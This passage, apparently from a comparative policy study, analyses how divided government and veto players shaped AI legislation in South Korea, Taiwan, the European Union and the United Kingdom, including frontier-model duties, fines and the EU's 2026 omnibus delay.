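South Korea's divided government ended in June 2025, when the Democrat Lee Jae-myung won the election to replace Yoon. Democrats have since controlled both the presidency and the legislature, so they have written the AI law's detailed rules and decided how strictly to enforce them.

South Korea has implemented its AI law slowly and lightly. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a Stimson Center paper by the security analyst Seungmin Helen Lee, traces the delays. The ministry promised a draft decree by June 2025 but published it in September, and the draft still left the definition of high-impact AI unclear. In a survey that December, 98 percent of 101 AI startups said they did not feel ready for the law. The grace period was partly a response to such complaints.

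Companies are still confused, which suggests that the law's text is as much a problem as their preparation. By late September 2026, the ministry's help desk had handled 461 online inquiries. *Gaps in interpretation across the AI Basic Act* (Cho Byeo-ri, 2026) reported that 212 of them concerned transparency and 117 concerned whether a system counted as high-impact. Legislators had left both questions, which together account for 71 percent of the inquiries, to later rules. *No room to slow AI* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026) reported that the government is rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, or by mid-year at the latest.

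The amendments passed so far mostly extend the act's supportive provisions. The first, passed in December 2025, merged nine bills. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) described it as largely a legal basis for programs the government had already announced. Edaily's *Six months of the AI Basic Act* (2026) reported that from July 2026, public bodies had to give AI products priority consideration when buying, and the government had to support people who struggle to use AI.

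South Korea's planned AI spending follows the same pattern. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *Safety budget trails performance and infrastructure by 224 times*, reported that the science ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion on safety and trust. Lee Ju-hee, a legislator from the governing party, obtained the ministry's budget plans.

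In November the strategy committee told ministries to amend existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' existing duties before adding any. It did so because legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The committee allowed quick legislation if AI misuse put lives or basic rights at risk. It also set up a task force on superintelligence, which must propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027.

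*Employers call for a longer suspension of AI Basic Act penalties* (Kim Si-so, 2026) reports that in December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to keep suspending penalties after the first year runs out in January. The federation argued that fines make no sense before the detailed standards are final. That is a fair complaint, but if the ministry keeps waiting for final standards, it may never have to fine anyone.

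### Taiwan's act and a weaker executive

Taiwan's government has been divided since 2024. Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won the presidency that January, but his party took 51 of the 113 seats in the Legislative Yuan. The Kuomintang (KMT) won 52, the Taiwan People's Party (TPP) won 8, and two independents aligned with the KMT. In summer 2025, activists close to the DPP forced recall votes against 31 KMT legislators and lost every one. In December, Cho Jung-tai, the premier Lai had appointed, refused to countersign a revenue-sharing law that the opposition had passed, which set off a dispute over whether a premier may refuse.

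The Legislative Yuan passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act that same month, on December 23, 2025. Taiwan's executive has no strong veto. The cabinet can ask the legislature to reconsider a bill, but a majority of all members, 57 votes, can uphold it. The KMT and TPP had 60 votes, so they did not need the DPP. In Tsebelis's terms, a Taiwanese president whose party lacks a legislative majority is hardly a veto player on ordinary laws, and Cho tried to become one by refusing to sign. South Korea is therefore the better test of whether an additional veto player stops a bill.

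*Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes how the cabinet and the legislature each worked on an AI bill. The National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet body, published a draft in July 2024, and the digital ministry took over in 2025. From April 2025, legislators held hearings and offered their own proposals, and ministry officials visited them to discuss these. The cabinet did not approve its own bill until August 28. K&L Gates' *Taiwan's Executive Yuan Has Passed the Draft Bill of the Basic Act* (2025) found it only slightly different from the 2024 draft.

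Taiwan's cabinet achieved at least one of its aims, which was to avoid creating a new regulator. The final act gives central authority to the existing science council (Focus Taiwan, *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare*, 2025). Legislators got a list of tasks that they can hold ministers to. The cabinet must set up a national strategy committee on AI, and the digital ministry must develop a system for classifying AI risks (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The digital ministry credited "the joint efforts of all parties" without attributing any clause to one of them. A government ministry has good reason to describe a law this way, so the phrase is weak evidence of how close the two sides were.

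The act has only 20 clauses. It sets out seven principles, including human autonomy, transparency and accountability, and commits the government to generous AI budgets and subsidies. One clause directs the government to protect workers' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legislative Yuan adopted Artificial Intelligence Basic Act including worker classification*. The same database classifies another clause, on AI applications that harm people's lives or bodies, as a potential ban. But the act contains no penalties, and nearly all of its provisions are directed at the government.

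Lai promulgated the AI Basic Act on January 14, 2026, according to *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, so the fight over countersignatures did not spread to it. The main follow-up so far is version 1.0 of the risk classification framework, which the digital ministry issued under Article 16, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Any binding limits on companies will have to come from later rules.

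| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| President's party at passage | People Power Party | DPP |
| Seats outside that party | 192 of 300 | 62 of 113 |
| Could the opposition pass the law alone? | Not over a veto | Yes |
| Duties on frontier developers | Assess, reduce and monitor risks | None |
| Largest fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None |
| In force | January 22, 2026, with most penalties suspended | January 14, 2026 |

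### Why the rivals agreed

Both laws offered something to legislators who had no interest in regulating AI. Korean lawmakers themselves claimed that 80 to 90 percent of their act promotes industry. The 0-to-10 example can show what this does to a vote. Suppose current law is at 1 and a legislator wants it to stay there. Such a legislator would reject any new duty. If the bill also brings industrial support worth *s* points to them, the limit rises:

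strongest acceptable bill = 2*x* − 1 + *s*

With *x* at 1 and *s* at 3, the legislator will accept a bill with a strength of up to 4. Subsidies are easier to trade than the preemption that American sponsors offered Republicans, because taxpayers pay for them and no party has to give up a law it already has.

Industrial policy can't explain the timing of South Korea's law. Legislators could have offered the same subsidies in 2021, when one party controlled both the presidency and the National Assembly, but they didn't. Industrial policy also can't explain why the law's regulatory provisions were so modest, since the subsidies should have made stricter rules easier to pass.

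A second possibility is that AI regulation was not identified with either party. The Korean evidence for this is fairly good. Kim Yong-min wanted the act to cover more and Park Jun-tae wanted weaker enforcement, as one would expect from a center-left and a conservative party, but neither party made its objection a condition for its votes. The pattern has lasted into unified government. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *About ten bills to amend the AI Basic Act*, counted nine amendments introduced in roughly six weeks from late June 2026. The sponsor's party did not predict how strict a bill was. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, now in opposition, proposed letting the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. Kim Hyun, the Democrat who had opposed disclosing training data, wanted companies to set limits on what AI agents may do. Other Democrats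 proposed loosening the act, for example by exempting simple photo editing from labeling.

The Korean bill avoided most of the partisan triggers described in the study of American state legislators. Its sponsors presented AI as a matter of growth and trust, and the bill went through a science committee used to such subjects. The defense exemption did activate one trigger, but the minister eased the conflict with a promise.

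The third explanation is that legislators agreed because the text committed them to little. This fits Taiwan well, where the act is nearly all principles and the DPP could vote for it without accepting anything beyond what its own cabinet had proposed. It fits South Korea only in part, because the South Korean act has definitions, orders and fines. There the parties agreed on the structure and left the hard choices to decrees and guidelines. The disagreements came back after the vote as help desk inquiries and amendment bills, too late to stop the law from passing.

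The fourth explanation is national competition. Both governments described their laws as a way to keep up with larger rivals, and Yoo said the act would help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. His successor under the Democrats, Bae Kyung-hoon, makes the same argument. In September 2026, responding to calls from American AI companies to slow down, he wrote that Korea could not do so, and that slowing down is a different matter for a country that is ahead than for one that is catching up (Ahn Se-jun, 2026, *AI needs 'speed responsibility', not speed limits*). Two ministers from rival parties hold nearly the same position, which is good evidence that competition is a shared concern.

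But competition favors laws that promote AI over laws that restrict it. President Trump uses the race with China as a reason not to regulate, and Bae used Korea's place in the race as a reason not to slow down. This argument can unite rival parties behind a bill that funds data centers, but it gives them no reason to support a clause that makes a developer hold back a dangerous model, and it may well give them a reason to oppose one.

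These explanations overlap, and two cases are too few to separate them. The Korean AI act may be less exceptional than its dramatic setting suggests. On the day it passed the act, the Korean Assembly also repealed an unpopular law restricting mobile phone subsidies, another change both parties wanted. Bills that both parties support often pass while the parties fight over something else, as Curry and Lee found in Congress.

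### Whether either law is an AI safety law

Taiwan's law puts no duty on the developers of the most capable models, so it is a mild, general AI law rather than an AI safety law.

On paper, South Korea's law meets the definition of an AI safety law. Article 32 requires developers of the most advanced systems to assess and limit severe risks, and legislators passed it nine months before California's governor signed SB 53. Officials called it the first law in the world to set safety duties for frontier AI, which is doubtful, since the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect three weeks before the Korean act. Still, a divided government passed it almost unanimously, which counts against the claim that divided government is an obstacle to AI safety legislation.

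The duty bound nobody when it took effect. Its backers can reply that the threshold is meant to catch future models, and that it is better to have the rule in place before an accident than to write it afterward. But the threshold is only one of three conditions, and the ministry can keep finding that a model does not meet the other two. Kim Sung-won, whose party was in government when the act passed, justified his 2026 bill by arguing that the act has no adequate system for managing high-risk models. His criticism suggests that the safety clause is at best a start.

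Helen Lee reported a different complaint from civil society groups, which think the act concentrates on paperwork and does little for people harmed by AI. If a chatbot turns someone's photograph into a sexual image, for example, the act would at most penalize the missing label. Korea's separate law on sexual deepfakes covers the image itself, with penalties of up to five years in prison.

### Whether weakness was the price of agreement

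With its deleted bans, tiny fines and long grace period, the Korean act looks like the weakened law that Krehbiel's model predicts. If Democrats had accepted these terms only to win conservative votes and avoid a veto, they would probably have wanted to strengthen the act once they held the presidency.

In 18 months of unified control, South Korea's Democrats have left the fines unchanged but suspended them for a year, described their approach as "minimum regulation", and passed amendments that mainly promote the industry. The two parties probably wanted roughly the same law to begin with. Pressure from companies led to the removal of the "prohibited AI" category, and companies can make the same arguments to either party.

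Taiwan's bill was also weak before the parties agreed on it. The cabinet's draft was already a short statement of principles in July 2024, before bargaining with the opposition began, and the cabinet changed little in it over the following year.

Other explanations also fit the Korean evidence. Eighteen months is a short time, and a government that has promised companies a grace period cannot easily raise fines during it. The existing law may also have reduced demand for a stronger one. A governing party has to answer for growth, so Democrats might have backed stricter rules in opposition than they do now that they hold the presidency.

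Kim Sung-won's bill on high-risk models may be better evidence about party rivalry than the December 2024 vote. In August 2026 it was pending in the Assembly, where the Democrats can pass or block any bill. Passing it would give an opponent credit for a tougher safety law than their own.

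## The European Union: an AI law passed with many veto players

South Korea's AI act needed the agreement of an assembly and a president. The European Union's AI Act needed a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in a Parliament with seven political groups, and the support of most of the 27 national governments, many of them coalitions. It passed anyway, in 2024. The Act is partly an AI safety law, because since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Most of its text, however, regulates AI more generally, in areas such as hiring and policing.

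No party controls any of the EU's main institutions, and no single election can give a rival party control of one, so the EU is neither divided nor unified in the American sense. The AI Act is therefore a test of the claim about veto points, and only indirectly of the claim about divided government.

### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive body, has the sole right to propose most EU laws. The Parliament, which voters elect every five years, and the Council of the EU, which consists of one minister from each country, can then amend a proposal. Both must approve the same text, so after each has settled its own position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to write one. Both bodies then vote on the result.

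Parliament can approve the text with a simple majority of the votes cast. It has no filibuster, and no president can veto the law, so the hardest threshold is usually in the Council. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, about 80 percent of EU laws pass by this method. It requires votes in favor from at least 55 percent of member countries (15 of 27), which together must have at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

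Thirteen countries of any size can block a law by not supporting it. A smaller group can also block it if the group includes at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population. The four-country minimum makes it harder for a few large states to stop proposals (Poptcheva and Devaney 2014). An abstention counts as a vote against.

### Three large countries and the missing fourth

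The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for foundation models, general systems such as GPT-4 that can be adapted to many tasks. After ChatGPT's release, Parliament added duties for developers of these models. It adopted that position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*.

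The trilogues were going fairly well until November 9, 2023. At a meeting that day, some governments rejected any plan to regulate foundation models, and Parliament's team reportedly left two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said that as they left he would have given the law a 10 percent chance at best, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

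On November 18 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted developers to follow a code of conduct and publish technical information about their models, with penalties only after repeated breaches. They argued that the risks lie in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. Andrew Ng made a similar argument against California's SB 1047 a year later. The three countries also had companies to protect, especially Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

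The three countries had about 211 million of the EU's 448 million people, or 47 percent. If they had voted against the Act, the other 24 would have had only 53 percent of the population, short of the required 65 percent. But a blocking minority needs at least four countries, so the Act would still have passed, 24 to 3. GZERO Media (2023) wrote that the three could form a blocking minority, but they would have needed a fourth country. Any country would have been enough, even Malta, with about 0.1 percent of the population.

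| Countries not voting yes | Share of EU population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 47% | Passes |
| France, Germany, Italy, Malta | 47% | Blocked |
| France, Germany, Italy, Austria | 49% | Blocked |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 32% | Passes |

Austria was the most likely fourth country. PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* named it among the four whose opposition could derail the law in early 2024. But Austria worried that the Act protected personal data too little, while France thought it burdened developers too much. They could have voted down the text together, but they would have struggled to agree on a replacement.

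### Why France gave way

Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, but the governments still had to approve it. EDRi, a digital rights group that wanted a stricter law, wrote in *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024) that France and Germany spent the following weeks trying to assemble a blocking minority.

Germany's position depended on its governing coalition. The digital minister, Volker Wissing, belonged to the liberal Free Democrats, who wanted lighter rules than their partners. When German coalition partners cannot agree on an EU law, Germany normally abstains, which would have counted as a vote against. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that Wissing was isolated and had to drop his objections. According to Mangin, in *Artificial intelligence*, Wissing announced Germany's support on January 30 and said he had won improvements for small and medium-sized companies.

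To block the law without Germany, France would have needed Italy, Austria and either Spain, Poland or several smaller countries. Spain had negotiated the deal on the governments' behalf. Italy chose to avoid a dispute because it was chairing the G7, which had AI on its agenda. The French government was divided too. Its economy ministry disliked the rules on models, but the culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders, and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for police.

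Belgium, which began chairing the Council's meetings in January, also refused to reopen the main provisions. On the earlier 0-to-10 scale, suppose that current law is at 1, France wants rules at 3, and the deal is at 5. France would choose 3 if it could amend the text, but if it must choose between 5 and 1, it is barely willing to accept 5. A government that disliked the deal could therefore still prefer it to having no law.

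The 27 ambassadors approved the Act unanimously on February 2, 2024. Like the US Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium, this vote is a poor measure of agreement. Once France could not block the Act, voting against it would have lost France goodwill without changing the outcome.

### What each side got

Negotiators settled the rules on models within the first 22 hours of the 37-hour final trilogue. Police use of AI took up much of the remaining time. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to models seemed to have prevailed over the codes of conduct.

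The Act sets two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models, which negotiators had called foundation models. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

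Parliament therefore won binding duties, but on fewer developers than it had wanted, since its 2023 text would have made every developer of a foundation model identify and reduce risks. The law also adopted a modified version of the joint paper's ideas. Developers can show that they comply with their legal duties by following a code of practice. The Commission could not fine them until August 2026, a year after the duties began, so the first year somewhat resembled the arrangement that France, Germany and Italy had proposed.

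France also obtained regular updates to the systemic-risk threshold and recognition of business secrets in the Act's preamble, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. As models grow, these updates will probably raise the threshold, which would remove smaller developers such as Mistral from the stricter tier.

National governments gained most on security. The Act exempts any use of AI for national security, which EDRi says France introduced when it chaired the Council. Parliament gave up a complete ban on live facial recognition by police in public places. Austria and Slovakia got little more than written statements of their concerns. The Commission kept the basic structure of its proposal and gained a new internal AI Office to supervise the models.

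The compromise gave almost every political group enough to support it. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records support from 97 percent of the center-right European People's Party members who voted, 99 percent of the center-left Socialists and Democrats, 90 percent of the liberal Renew group and 91 percent of the Greens. Those four groups supplied 420 of the yes votes. The far-right Identity and Democracy group also backed the Act, with 77 percent in favor. The Left was the only group that mostly voted no, by 21 to 4 with 4 abstentions.

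The pattern already existed in 2023, when members of the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists were among the 83 who voted for Parliament's draft in committee, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023). AI regulation did not divide left from right in the Parliament the way it had begun to in the United States. Even if it had, the center-right, center-left and liberal groups had enough votes to pass the Act on their own.

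### Weakening the law after adoption

The EU abandoned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, before either Parliament or the Council had voted on it. The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. Victims could have asked for evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

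Zenner's employer, Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, opposed the decision. The Commission adopted its plan the same day JD Vance criticized heavy AI regulation at the Paris summit, but such plans take weeks to prepare, so the timing is weak evidence that American pressure caused the decision. Few national governments supported the directive enthusiastically, and it might well have failed in the Council, but the Commission stopped it without a vote.

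On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed changing the AI Act itself as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Legislators moved the part on AI ahead of the rest. Companies were due to start complying with the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards for doing so were not ready. The omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. It also exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements.

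Parliament adopted its own version in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Talks with the Council failed in April over how the Act should treat products that other safety laws already cover, but the two sides reached a deal in early May. On June 16 Parliament approved the compromise by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The changes took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

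| Political group | Voted for the AI Act, 2024 | Voted for the omnibus, 2026 | Abstained on the omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 97% | 99% | 1% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 99% | 88% | 9% |
| Renew | 90% | 84% | 16% |
| Greens | 91% | 76% | 20% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 64% | 17% | 83% |
| Identity and Democracy (dissolved in 2024) | 77% | | |
| Patriots for Europe (formed in 2024) | | 26% | 66% |
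| Europe of Sovereign Nations (formed in 2024) | | 0% | 100% |
| The Left | 14% | 20% | 5% |

The 2026 figures are from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The groups that had passed the Act also passed the delay, and most of the new abstentions came from the right. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the right-wing groups thought the changes did not go far enough. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act but welcomed a new ban on apps that make fake nude images, which legislators had added after a scandal involving the chatbot Grok. That ban made the package easier for supporters of regulation to accept, as subsidies had done for opponents of regulation in South Korea.

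French members changed their votes more than any group did. Of the 73 who voted each time, 65 supported the AI Act, but only 7 supported the omnibus and 57 abstained. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* described abstentions by the French members of Renew and the Socialists, and opposition from the Patriots. A coalition that looks solid across the whole Parliament can thus lose most of its support among one country's members.

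#### The rules on the most capable models

The omnibus delayed general AI rules but left the safety duties on frontier models in place. *Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 announcement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), does not list the duties for general-purpose models among the delays. The omnibus also gave the AI Office more power. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the office now has sole authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems whose underlying model comes from the same company or corporate group, and it can inspect companies remotely or on site.

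On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

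Industry lobbying explains this pattern only in part. It could account for the delay for high-risk systems, which thousands of ordinary companies sell or use, but frontier developers had at least as much money to lobby with, and their duties were not delayed. When the omnibus passed, the duties on models had already applied for almost a year, and most large developers had agreed to follow the code of practice. Delaying these duties would have meant withdrawing rules that companies were already obeying, and the missing standards would not have justified doing so.

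#### Whether implementation is another veto point

Under the strict definition, nothing after the AI Act's adoption counts as a veto point, because no one could weaken the Act alone. Supporters of the omnibus needed a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, just as supporters of the Act had.

A long delay between passing a law and applying it still gives opponents another chance to change it, as it did in Colorado. In the EU, the missing standards made this easier, because even members who liked the high-risk rules could see the problem with enforcing them in August 2026. The change took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the AI Act.

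The Commission comes closest to holding an additional veto. Only it can propose reopening a law, and it ended the Liability Directive by withdrawing its own proposal. The Act left it about 20 pieces of detailed legislation to write, and from August 2026 it also decides whether to enforce the duties on model providers. If its AI Office never opened a case, those duties would have little force, and neither Parliament nor the governments could easily make it act. France seems to have understood this in 2024. After losing the argument over the text, it asked to be closely involved in the office's work.

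### The United Kingdom's promised bill

The United Kingdom has very few veto players. In July 2024 the Labour Party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, which gave it one of the largest majorities in modern British history. The unelected House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them, and by convention it does not block a government's manifesto promises.

Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. That month's King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for Parliament, repeated the idea more cautiously, as something the government would seek to do. By the end of 2025, almost 18 months later, ministers had not published a bill, even though no veto player stood in the way.

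Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay to ministers' wish to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was planning a broader bill for a later session. It would also cover copyright, which was bound to slow it down. The Lords had spent that spring fighting the government over AI companies' use of copyrighted work, sending a data bill back to the Commons several times. The data bill became law in June without the protections the Lords wanted.

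The same law made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without consent, as Labour had also promised. The government could therefore legislate on AI when it chose to. As in the US Congress, the measure against a harm with identifiable victims moved ahead of the one meant to prevent possible disasters.

### How far the comparison goes

The EU, with 27 governments and a Parliament, passed strong rules for frontier models, while Britain's single-party government produced no AI bill in its first 18 months. This contrast can be reconciled with Tsebelis's argument that change is harder with more veto players, because his theory concerns which changes are possible and does not predict that a government with few veto players will make them. The theory allows for a British government that could pass an AI bill but doesn't want to.

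The EU's law is also consistent with the theory. When a subject has few rules and every veto player wants some, there is a large set of laws they would all accept, even if there are many veto players. The EU was in this situation in 2023. France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties for foundation models but still wanted an AI law. A single European law would also spare companies from following 27 national ones. Unlike preemption in the United States, it would not displace any frontier safety laws, because no EU country had one.

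The omnibus is harder to reconcile with the theory. Many veto players should make strict rules hard to loosen as well as hard to pass, yet the EU relaxed its high-risk rules in eight months. The most likely explanation is that the Commission, most governments and the center of Parliament had all moved in the same direction. In late 2024 EU leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" to make European companies more competitive. Because the theory concerns the distance between veto players, it predicts little resistance when they move together. But anyone could explain any outcome this way by identifying the players' preferences only after seeing the result.

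The EU and Britain also differ in much besides the number of veto players. The EU settled its rules on models before Trump returned to office, while Labour had to deal with his administration soon after making its promise. The EU's market of about 450 million people gives it more power over American developers than Britain has, and British ministers were trying to attract those companies' investment. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. Still, the two cases rule out the simplest version of the claim, since the EU passed an AI safety law despite its many veto players and Britain did not pass one despite Labour's large majority.

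The rules on who can block a law still mattered a great deal. By Tsebelis's definition, France was never a veto player on the AI Act, because the Council could pass it without French agreement. Parliament was a veto player, and so was the Council, acting by qualified majority. If the EU had required unanimity, as it still does for most tax laws, France could have insisted on a code of conduct in November 2023, and Parliament would have had to accept that or go without an AI Act.
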